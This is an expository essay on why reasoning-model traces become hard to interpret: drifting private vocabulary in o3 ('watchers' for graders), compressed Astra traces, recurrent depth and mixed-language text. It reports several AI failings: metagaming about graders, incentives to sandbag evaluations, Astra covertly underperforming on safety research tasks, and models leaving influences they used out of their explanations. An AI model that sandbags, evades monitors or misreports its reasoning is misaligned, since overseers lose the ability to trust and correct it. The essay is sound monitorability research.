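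In one of the problems, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but gives new customers 30% off. The outcome-trained Llama model wrote, "The cost of the dog is $100." It then subtracted the discount and correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70. "The cost of the dog" has come to mean the groomer's bill. This is clear from the question, but someone with only the trace would probably conclude that John paid $100 for a dog.

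Word meanings can shift even when models learn to use the words to communicate. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), small neural networks first learned a human vocabulary from examples and then adapted it through reinforcement learning. After the second stage, their word meanings were much further from the human ones than before in every condition.

### What happened to o3's vocabulary

The best-documented case in a commercial model is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied its traces from several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They looked at a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at making o3 more capable, before any safety training.

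"Metagaming" here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. For example, a model playing an employee who is tempted to falsify a log might consider how the test's automatic scorer works. In such passages, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or overseeing it. It rarely wrote these words early in this training, but it came to write them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. What "scoreboard" means in a trace therefore depends partly on which checkpoint wrote it.

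Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that these terms were hard to identify and took extensive manual review to find. One shortcut is to divide a word's frequency in the traces by its frequency in ordinary web text and look for extreme values. Schoen and colleagues did this in an earlier paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), using web word counts published in 2017. They found that "overshadow" appeared up to about 60,000 times as often in the traces as on the web. At that ratio, a word that makes up one in a million words on the web would make up 6 in every 100 words of a trace.

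Such counts easily pick out "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions", but they don't measure what a word refers to. "Scoreboard" is a normal word in a trace about a game, and a moderate rise in its frequency would not reveal that it now meant the model's own grader. OpenAI draws the same contrast between words like "scoreboard" and the conspicuous ones in its 2026 study, published on its alignment research blog.

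Many of the conspicuous words also seem to have a different origin. The released version of o3 sometimes repeated phrases like "disclaim disclaim illusions" at length. Traces from before the safety training contain far less of this repetition, although they already use "Myself" and "Redwood" oddly and give "watchers" and "scoreboard" their new senses. Schoen concluded that the safety training largely caused the repetition. OpenAI had trained o3 directly on the text of example traces at that stage, which might be expected to make its reasoning clearer, and Schoen said the result surprised him. A later reader may lose little by skipping the repeated filler, but one who skips "watchers" could miss that the model thought it was being graded.

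"Redwood" could mislead a reader in another way, because it is the name of a real organisation. When METR tested GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the test to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model uses "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, though it may have been mistaken about who was testing it. Across five of their tests, "Redwood" appeared in the traces more often than "OpenAI". A historian who found "this dataset might come from Redwood" in an old trace could easily mistake it for evidence that Redwood Research was involved.

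Nobody has fully explained "autop". The released o3 wrote of an "OpenAI autop grader", and elsewhere used "autop-run" for something like a system that runs tests. The word was almost absent at the start of capability training and became much more common during it. Schoen's best guess is that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. It could refer to a particular grader o3 had read about, but he thinks it is more likely a general shorthand for testing equipment because its uses are so varied.

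Some familiar words also became less precise. In one trace, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In another, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while discussing the same scorer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test or in training, even though both terms appeared in the trace.

### Decoding "watchers might check"

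Schoen cites "watchers might check" as an example of odd wording that seems useful in o3's reasoning. Suppose a reader in 2050 finds this line in a trace from the Log Falsification test, in which the model plays an agent that has recorded values above a permitted threshold and has reasons to hide them. The reader wants to know whether the model expected someone in the story to inspect the log or suspected that the whole situation was a test. If it suspected a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would have done in a real job.

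In this line, "watchers" could mean inspectors in the story, programs that monitor files for changes (which programmers often call watchers), or whoever is grading the model.

A reader can try to work out what "watchers" means in a trace by searching the archive for other uses of the word and noting what the watchers do in each. Watchers that respond when a file changes are probably programs. Watchers that award points or read the model's reasoning are unlikely to be programs of that kind, or inspectors in a story about a log. This method doesn't require access to the model, but it requires a lot of text. In the test where "Redwood" was most common, it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens, or three or four times in a trace of 10,000 tokens. A few hundred such traces would supply about a thousand examples, but a hospital that has kept only one trace, in which the puzzling word appears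 once, would have no other uses to compare.

Next, the reader compares this setting with others, such as a repeated game in which the model can cooperate or defect, and a software task that cannot be completed. Neither has a log for anyone to inspect. If the watchers appear there too, and still seem to award points, they are probably not characters from the first story. The reader can make this comparison from an archive alone if it covers a range of tasks and includes the prompts.

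An archive contains only the comparisons that somebody recorded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had access to the model, so they could design their own. In one version of a test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another, that scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated rose during training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. Ordinary records rarely include two prompts that differ in just one respect, so a later reader would usually need new samples from the model to make this kind of comparison.

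Comparing checkpoints helps the reader judge how likely each sense is. The ordinary meaning is more likely if the line came from early in o3's capability training, and the grader is more likely if it came from late in that training. OpenAI could make this comparison by reading old traces if it had kept them labelled by checkpoint. If it had kept only the weights, somebody would have to run them. Customers normally have neither, so the closest they can get is comparing released versions.

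The released version of a model may also contain fewer examples than earlier checkpoints. In Log Falsification, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% at a late capability checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down.

Software can do some of the comparison between periods. It represents a word by the words that appear around it in each period, finds the words with the most similar contexts, and measures how far the representation has moved. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) applied this method to 17 words from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using only the posts, divided by year for PTT and by week for Moltbook. But the results for individual words can be imprecise. On PTT,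 an expression translated as "double-standard" had an average drift score of 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 2.02, even with nine comparisons spanning 2016 to 2024. A high score also shows only that the contexts have changed, so somebody still has to read examples to find out what the word now means.

If the evidence suggests that "watchers" means the grader, a reader with the original weights could test this by replacing the word with "graders", letting the model continue from that point many times, and then repeating the test with "inspectors". If the continuations stayed much the same with "graders" but changed with "inspectors", that would be good evidence for the private sense. Without the weights, the reader can set aside part of the archive before starting, predict how "watchers" will be used there, and check. This test can expose a bad guess, but it is weaker because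 it cannot show how the word affected this particular trace.

Asking the model for a definition may not help much. nostalgebraist, who writes about AI under a pseudonym, asked o3 to think about a string of words it often uses, including "marinade", "illusions" and "disclaim", until it worked out what they meant. It tried counting letters, taking initials and swapping in synonyms. Then it began repeating the same words, 14 times in one stretch, without identifying this as the behaviour it had been asked to explain. Schoen objects that a model's failure to explain a word does not show that it cannot use the word in its reasoning. That seems right, but it also means that any explanation the model gives would need checking against how it uses the word.

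Sometimes comparing other examples does not settle what a word means. The published traces include "Myself (analysis channel)" and "Myself as ChatGPT"; the analysis channel is where o3 writes its reasoning, separately from its reply to the user. "Myself" seems to mean the part of the model that reasons privately in the first phrase, but just the model in the second. Nostalgebraist initially favoured the narrower sense and later came to doubt it. Schoen, who has read many traces that OpenAI has not released, thinks o3 often distinguishes the two, most clearly in the repeated game. A larger public archive might resolve this without anyone running o3 again.

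### The dispute over whether drift is the default

Schoen believes that outcome training produces significant semantic drift unless a developer takes steps to prevent it. He expects familiar words to shift in meaning, much as they do among people who live apart from other speakers, but he doesn't claim that models invent new languages from nothing. If a company's traces are in clean, helpful-sounding English, he suspects that the company has trained on them, deliberately or by accident.

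Nostalgebraist regards o3 as an outlier and found even its traces from before the safety training less legible than those of any other model, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models. Several of these are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, legibility depends on the details of the training and on how the model wrote when reinforcement learning began. A model that starts with a clear style of reasoning may keep it.

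Another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, reached a similar conclusion after reading hundreds of traces from models with published weights, and thinks much of their odd wording imitates human shorthand. 1a3orn considers "watchers", used for a grader, a bit of new jargon, much less inventive than what children could quickly make up. OpenAI's later models also may not count as separate evidence, because they probably learned some of their habits from o3's traces. 1a3orn doubted that the odd words were common in these traces until seeing the word frequencies, but still thought the published examples were picked for their strangeness. The unusual words were even more common in answers to science questions than in the tests of deceptive behaviour.

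Much of the disagreement is about facts that companies have not disclosed. Schoen says that clear traces from Gemini or Grok prove nothing either way unless outsiders know whether Google or xAI trained on them. Nostalgebraist replies that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because an illegible trace counts in its favour and a legible one can always be attributed to a hidden countermeasure. This complaint is fair, but the alternative has much the same weakness. Unless outsiders know how a model wrote before reinforcement learning, they can attribute any clear trace to the model having written clearly from the start.

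One piece of evidence for the default view has weakened. Jose's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models often wrote nonsensical passages, while Claude models were more legible. Jose noted in an online account of the study that DeepSeek-V3, from which R1 was trained, almost never writes such text, which suggested that reinforcement learning was the cause. But when nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with a different hosting company in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3 and R1 answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that a faulty hosting setup had probably contaminated the original results, but thought Schoen's broader claims still held up fairly well.

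That correction doesn't affect the evidence from o3, which comes from OpenAI's own checkpoints, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics. Several setups, especially those that made token choice more random, produced accurate answers alongside traces with nonsensical tokens. Since only some setups did this, the result fits nostalgebraist's emphasis on the details of training at least as well as it fits Schoen's view.

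Claude's prose also has some odd usage. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Programmers already say they "land" a change when they add it to a shared codebase, so a reader with an old software glossary could work this out, but the glossary would not include o3's meaning of "watchers".

The evidence supports the claim that outcome training can change what words mean, and that it did so in o3. How often this happens in other models is unknown. Researchers could find out by training base models from several families on the same difficult tasks, without rewarding the traces or providing example traces, and tracking how the meanings of a few hundred words change between checkpoints. Sullivan and Koller's experiment is a small start, but it measured whether readers could guess the answer and did not track the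 meanings of individual words.

Information about newer models is patchy. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs at OpenAI. Schoen says the traces of the later GPT-5 models read much more like ordinary assistant prose, which he again takes as a sign that training has shaped them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could follow much of what OpenAI's 2026 models wrote.

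OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on verbalised metagaming, so the company still tracks the kind of reasoning in which o3's private terms appeared. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. That does not rule out private vocabulary, because a model that writes "watchers" for its grader is not necessarily concealing anything, and a search for hidden messages could easily miss the word.

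## Compressed reasoning and steps that were never written

A later reader can search other traces for a private word such as "watchers", but may not notice that a step is missing if the model never wrote it. Some of the newest models write far fewer steps than their predecessors, so an archive of traces from 2026 may have more of these gaps than one from 2024.

### Why traces are getting shorter

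Each token in a trace requires another pass through the model's layers, and the user has to wait for it. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (late 2025) examined how monitorability changes with the amount of computation a model uses while answering. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests.

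Developers can also make length part of the reward. Instead of *R*(*x*, *y*), training then uses

*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ|*z*|

where |*z*| is the number of tokens in the trace and λ is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and λ is 0.0001. A correct answer after a 3,000-token trace scores 0.7, and the same answer after a 1,000-token trace scores 0.9, so training favours the shorter one. The penalty takes no account of what a reader needs. The model can drop any step that it can do without, even if nobody else can follow the argument once the step has gone.

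Training can also make traces more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three test models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor, in one case because of compression. Rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output improved monitorability in all three. This could help with future traces, but it can't add anything to those already in an archive. A trace can also be very informative about an output by stating it without giving the reasons.

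Stronger models may write less even if nobody penalises length, because they can do more before they need to write anything. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of this that OpenAI published on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues looked at pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. They measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far models can control what their traces contain.

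Models did better without written reasoning when their base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining exists largely to lower this number, so a company that is only trying to build a better base model may get shorter traces as a side effect.

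draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all the leading companies to publish the same comparison. A correlation across models is hard to interpret, since a newer base model usually differs from an older one in several ways at once.

A test cited by Understanding AI helps show the size of the recent change. GPT-6 Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. At that ratio, Astra would solve a task about 90% of the time if Fable 5.1 solved it half the time, and about 49% of the time if Fable 5.1 solved it 10% of the time.

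A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write its reasoning out, which is one reason to be careful with OpenAI's study. Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

### Recurrent depth

Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing a trace. Of these changes, recurrent depth has attracted the most attention. A standard model passes activations through each layer once before it produces a token. A model with recurrent depth sends them back to an earlier layer, so some layers process them more than once before it produces the token.

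Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model whose activations go through layers 2 and 3 three times. The full path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which is eight layers of processing. In general, a model with *n* layers that runs *k* of them *r* times has a depth of *n* + *k*(*r* − 1).

The repeated layers use the same weights each time, so the model gets more processing steps but no more room to store knowledge. Astral Codex Ten argues that looping helps less than adding new layers would. But Understanding AI suggests that 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while needing less memory.

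Looping can leave less of the reasoning in an archive, because the model can keep more of its intermediate results in activations, which the system discards. A shallower model would have had to write some of those results down. Adding ordinary layers would have the same effect, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and developers have been doing that for years. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. For a later reader, the number of steps a model can take between one token and the next matters more than whether it uses loops to take them.

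Public knowledge of how Astra works is incomplete. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, the first report, appeared before the model's release and described a technique that improved Astra's performance but meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". On 5 September, TNW (2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities, and noted that the company had not confirmed them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

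Pachocki also came closest to giving a figure when he wrote that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the number of processing layers that have to run one after another, counting repeats. OpenAI has not said how many layers GPT-4 had, so outsiders know only the approximate ratio. (The layer counts that Astral Codex Ten gives for GPT-4 and Astra are illustrative guesses.) If the ratio is right, the longest chain of dependent steps that Astra can complete between tokens is at most about twice as long as GPT-4's, and a calculation that needs ten times as many steps still has to pass through the text.

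Most commentators accept that Astra uses recurrent depth. Understanding AI states this as fact, while draganover, writing in December, says only that the model is "reportedly" looped. The number of layers that repeat, and how often they repeat, is not public.

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. In September, the company was confident that architectural changes had not caused this, according to The Stack, and *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI ruled out recurrent depth. Two months later, OpenAI researchers said that architecture can improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. Both statements may be true, because the first was about a change in one model and the second was about models in general. Only OpenAI could check the first claim, because that would require training a version of Astra without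 recurrent depth.

### What Astra leaves out

Outsiders can't normally read the raw traces of commercial models, so Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, elicited traces from four such models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These traces may differ from the models' native ones. The researchers say they cannot establish that the text is the genuine reasoning, but they have some indirect evidence that the two are similar. On 80 competition mathematics problems, Astra answered 93.8% correctly with elicited reasoning and 97.5% with its native reasoning. For two models with readable native traces, the elicited traces used similar wording and a similar mix of activities, but were typically about 1.4 times as long.

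| Model | Native reasoning tokens per problem | Elicited output tokens per problem | Tree width | Tree depth | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,903 | 1,752 | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,526 | 3,925 | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24,087 | 16,283 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27,846 | 27,851 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

The token counts are averages for the mathematics problems, and the tree figures are medians. Astra's native reasoning was about half as long as Sol's and a tenth as long as Sonnet 5's. These counts come from the companies' own interfaces, so the ranking does not depend on the elicited text. The ranking was the same for programming tasks and for difficult questions in other subjects. Comparisons between companies are rough because OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently.

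Luo and colleagues drew the trees by having a language model outline each trace as a series of steps and match every passage to the steps it worked on. A passage that goes back to an earlier step adds a branch. Width is the largest number of entries at any one step, depth is the last step the trace reaches, and size is the total number of entries. The four models' traces were about equally deep, but Astra's had far fewer branches. Either Astra considered fewer alternatives or it considered them without writing them down. The researchers warn that a small tree does not prove that a model did less computation.

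The researchers also compressed each trace with zlib, a standard program that saves space by replacing repeated strings. Astra's traces shrank the least on all three sets of tasks, which suggests that they contain less repetition. Part of the difference may be due to length alone, since a short text has fewer repeated strings to replace.

Astra's traces seem to be short mostly because they contain fewer steps. When the researchers split the traces into short units, Astra's units were about as long as those of Sol and Opus, but there were fewer of them. However, the software split the traces at punctuation and blank lines, and Astra often leaves out punctuation, so one Astra unit could contain several steps that Sol would have written as separate sentences.

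One of the mathematics problems required checking that 420261 divided by 101 is 4161. Astra wrote "verify 420261/1014161 yes". There is no equals sign between the divisor and the answer, so at first glance it looks like a division by 1,014,161.

A careful reader can still decode the digits 1014161 by trying each place where they might split into a divisor and an answer. If the divisor is 10, the answer should be 14161, but 420261 divided by 10 is 42026.1. If the divisor is 1014, the answer should be 161, but it is about 414. Only 101 and 4161 work. A reader who tried every split would be certain of this without knowing anything about Astra.

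Sol wrote the check out in full. It computed 101 × 4161 by adding 416100 and 4161, and noted that the result was exactly 420261. Opus split 4161 into 4000 and 161, multiplied each by 101 to get 404000 and 16261, and added them. Both methods are correct, and Astra's line doesn't show whether it used either.

Another example depends on background knowledge. While checking a chemical formula with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms, Astra wrote the sum of the valence electrons as 48 + 18 + 36 = 102. Unlike Sol and Opus, it did not mention that each carbon atom contributes 4 electrons, each hydrogen 1 and each oxygen 6. Any reader can look up those numbers in a chemistry textbook, and presumably will still be able to in 2050.

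### Strong and weak readers

Luo and colleagues also tested whether other models could use the traces. They gave each reader model an elicited trace without the separate final answer and had it answer the problem without writing any reasoning of its own. All the readers used traces from Sol and Opus with little loss of accuracy. Strong readers also did nearly as well with Astra's traces as Astra had. Weaker readers, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, fell further behind, although Astra's traces still helped them a great deal.

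Many of the failures were strange because the correct answer was in the trace. Astra's traces explicitly included it for 73 of the 80 problems. Haiku 4.5 got 18 problems wrong, 15 of them with the answer in the trace it had received. The same was true of 11 of GPT-5.4 Nano's 16 mistakes and 11 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 15.

One problem concerns a test with four questions, each on a topic chosen at random from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The task is to find the probability that number theory appears, given that the other three topics do. In its short trace, Astra counts 24 possible sequences with number theory and 36 without, and answers 24/60, or 2/5. GPT-5.4 Nano answered 2/3, perhaps because it divided 24 by 36. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 4/7, and Haiku 4.5 answered correctly.

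Missing steps can't easily explain a mistake like this, because the trace contained everything the reader needed. The weaker models may have had trouble with Astra's clipped style or failed to recognise which number was the conclusion. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the traces differed in content, style and correctness as well as compression, so the test does not isolate the cause. They predict that expanding Astra's traces would restore most of their usefulness to weak readers and make little difference to strong ones, but they have not tested this.

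These results are fairly encouraging for a reader in 2050, who will probably have better models than any in this test. The earlier finding that longer traces help small models more than large ones also suggests that short traces are mainly a problem for weak readers. But a reader that gets the right answer may not have filled the gaps the way Astra did.

### What a reader can put back

A capable reader can supply a missing calculation because its result does not depend on who does it. The reader cannot derive a motive or a rejected option, because these are facts about one particular run. If a hospital's AI system wrote only "normal blood test, no scan, review in six weeks", a doctor can reconstruct a sensible argument for that advice but cannot tell whether the system rejected an ultrasound or never considered one.

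A reader without the original question may be unable to restore even a routine step with confidence. In one algebra problem, Astra derived (*b* − *c*)(*a* + *b* + *c* − 3) = 0 and immediately concluded that *a* + *b* + *c* = 3. This follows only if *b* and *c* are different, as Sol and Opus both stated. Someone who has only the trace can't check whether the question rules out *b* = *c*, and so can't tell whether Astra relied on that condition or missed the other case.

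Even a reader who has the question may supply a different argument from the one the model used. Luo and colleagues include a puzzle about a murder at a dinner party, in which the solver must work out where each guest was during each of four hours. Their solution first places Ms Scarlett and Mr Green in the Billiard Room, then uses this to identify the Library as the murder scene.

Astra wrote these steps in the opposite order. Its trace has the line "Crime library because a M + b W + c W P Plum=5". The lower-case letters are hours, and the capitals are Mustard, White and Peacock. One guest in the first hour, one in the second and three in the third make five, which matches a clue about the Library. Astra then uses the Library to place Scarlett and Green in the Billiard Room. If Astra had written only the finished timetable, someone reconstructing its reasoning from the published solution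 would have produced a valid argument, but with the steps in the wrong order.

For many purposes, steps missing from a trace would not matter. An engineer who can calculate whether a beam will hold doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer, and neither does a mathematician who can prove the theorem independently. The same applies to tax calculations, computer code and much medical advice. In these cases, a compressed trace may be as useful as a long one, and the reviewer may not need either.

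The argument is weaker when a reviewer wants to know what the model would do in other cases. Suppose a model approves a dose of 340 mg and its trace doesn't explain why. The patient weighed 68 kg and the guideline was 5 mg per kilogram, so a reader can derive the dose by multiplying. But the patient's previous prescription was also for 340 mg, and the model may have copied it. The dose was correct for this patient either way, but a model that copies old prescriptions will make mistakes whenever a patient's weight has changed, and those mistakes could be serious.

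The hospital could investigate this without the model by searching its files for patients whose weight had changed between prescriptions and checking which dose the model approved. This would be good evidence of how the model usually handled such cases, though it would not prove what happened in the original one. A hospital with only one file would need the original model to investigate.

A valid derivation also doesn't help answer questions about responsibility. The Hugging Face investigators needed the agents' own traces to establish a motive, and OpenAI has since found a case where the traces provide less evidence. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks, but most of its traces contained no obvious decision to do so, and its motive remains unclear.

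Even longer traces often left out things that influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the original test counted as faithful by other measures. A later reader might therefore find signs of an unmentioned influence in how an argument develops, but would struggle to confirm it from a single trace.

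Better readers may repair a model's mistakes without noticing. If Astra did forget the case where *b* = *c*, a strong mathematician would probably supply the missing condition automatically and conclude the reasoning was sound. Anyone who expands a compressed trace should therefore put the added steps in brackets, as editors do when they restore missing words in a damaged manuscript.

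## Mixed languages and garbled text

An English reader may be unable to follow even a complete trace if the model switched to another language or wrote gibberish. Some of these passages could be fully recovered by a later reader while others could not be recovered at all, so labeling them all "corrupted" would hide which ones are still usable.

An English trace from a hospital's AI system might contain "blood test 正常, no scan". A reader can look up 正常 in a Chinese dictionary and find that it means "normal". But the reader has to identify the right language, because a word like 大丈夫 means "all right" in Japanese and a manly or heroic man in Chinese. In "blood test 大丈夫", only the Japanese sense fits.

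A model can also give a foreign word a private meaning, as o3 did with the English word "watchers". If a model used 老师, Chinese for "teacher", to mean the program that grades its work, a dictionary would mislead the reader. A translated copy of the trace would be worse, because it would contain only "teacher", with no sign that the model had switched languages. It is safer to keep the original characters next to any translation.

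Some traces contain words that make no sense in context. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1, working on a chemistry question, writes "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". The molecule is benzyne, and the name of a Finnish composer has replaced the end of the word. A chemist can repair that sentence. Another excerpt on the same question contains "PHÂN Laoboot". PHÂN is a Vietnamese word that can mean "divide", but that doesn't explain the phrase.

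As with "watchers", other traces from the same model can help. If 老师 appears in forty traces, usually near talk of points and marks, it probably has a settled use, while a word that appears once among fragments of unrelated languages is probably noise.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

Language mixing became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model became good at solving problems, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages within a response. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from multilingual text, especially English and Chinese.

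A model trained on a lot of Chinese text assigns some probability to a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence. Outcome training can reinforce this switch in the same way that it can reinforce a word's private meaning.

DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on more examples, some unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

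A language-consistency reward can be very simple. Training might use

*R*(*x*, *y*) + β*c*(*z*)

where *c*(*z*) is the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the intended language, and β sets how much this counts. A 1,000-word English trace with 50 Chinese words would have a *c*(*z*) of 0.95. R1's tidier language is therefore partly a product of training on the trace itself. It is a fairly harmless form of such training, because it takes no account of what the trace says. For the same reason, it can't prevent private meanings. "Watchers" counts as an English word whatever the model means by it.

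DeepSeek reported that the reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" in R1, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed. DeepSeek accepted this because people preferred the more readable traces, and R1 still performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

One possible explanation for the drop in performance is that switching languages helped R1-Zero a little, perhaps because some steps were easier for it to continue in Chinese. Another is that adding any term to the reward makes training focus slightly less on correct answers. Either way, most of the mixed text could still be ordinary words that a bilingual reader would understand.

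### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

Language mixing has also appeared in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's programming model released in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from a nearly final version were in a non-Latin script, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The figure was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. A 10,000-token trace would therefore contain about 55 such tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two from GPT-5.

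The increase is about 34-fold, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the GPT-5.2 version had slightly fewer of these tokens than GPT-5. The count also excludes foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, including French, Turkish and Vietnamese words such as PHÂN.

Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. If so, a reader in 2050 could translate many of them with a dictionary or translation program. But Apollo also found them more often when the model's reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. In those loops, a foreign word may be a symptom of the breakdown, and a fluent translation could make the passage look more purposeful than it was. The system card gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how many words belong to each group or whether any had shifted in meaning.

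### Jose's test of garbled traces

Jose's October 2025 study remains the main attempt to measure garbled reasoning across many models. He gave 14 models difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

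Jose divided each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility. A score of 1 meant the text was perfectly clear, 3 meant it was somewhat condensed, and anything above 5 meant it was hard to monitor. The "benz Sibelius" excerpt scored 5, and the one with PHÂN scored 8.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible traces, but each returned to readable prose for its final answer. Legibility did not differ noticeably between larger and smaller models. The traces usually began clearly and became less legible as they went on, and harder questions produced more illegible text.

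To test whether QwQ was using this text, Jose cut each of its traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more. He then gave QwQ the part before the cut and made it answer immediately. QwQ did much worse than it had with the full trace.

The abstract of his paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy, while his online account reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers. Both figures can describe the same result, because the first measures the change in right answers and the second the change in wrong ones. Suppose QwQ originally answered 40 out of 100 questions correctly. A 53% fall would leave about 19 correct answers, and the 21 lost would raise the number of wrong answers from 60 to 81, an increase of about 35%. The grader could also mark an answer partly correct, so other starting scores would fit too.

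Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model. A commenter objected that the test also removes any sensible reasoning that comes after the illegible text. If a trace contains a clear set-up, then gibberish, then the decisive calculation, cutting it at the gibberish also removes the calculation, so the model would do worse even if the gibberish had contributed nothing.

Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. This makes it less likely that he was discarding much good text in the first bad chunk, but it doesn't address the objection about later text. A better control would be to cut equally long, fully legible traces at similar points. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss would be due to stopping early.

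The commenter proposed deleting only the nonsensical words and then training the model on the cleaned traces so that it would adapt to their absence, and was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as illegible as o3's, partly because it is hard to identify automatically which odd words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it responded only that it was confused. He had planned a similar experiment but never ran it.

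A second test gives evidence against a powerful hidden code. Jose had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether its less legible attempts were more often correct. The results varied by question, and the average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, close to zero. So the illegible text didn't generally work better for QwQ than plain language, though real effects in opposite directions on different questions could still cancel out in the average.

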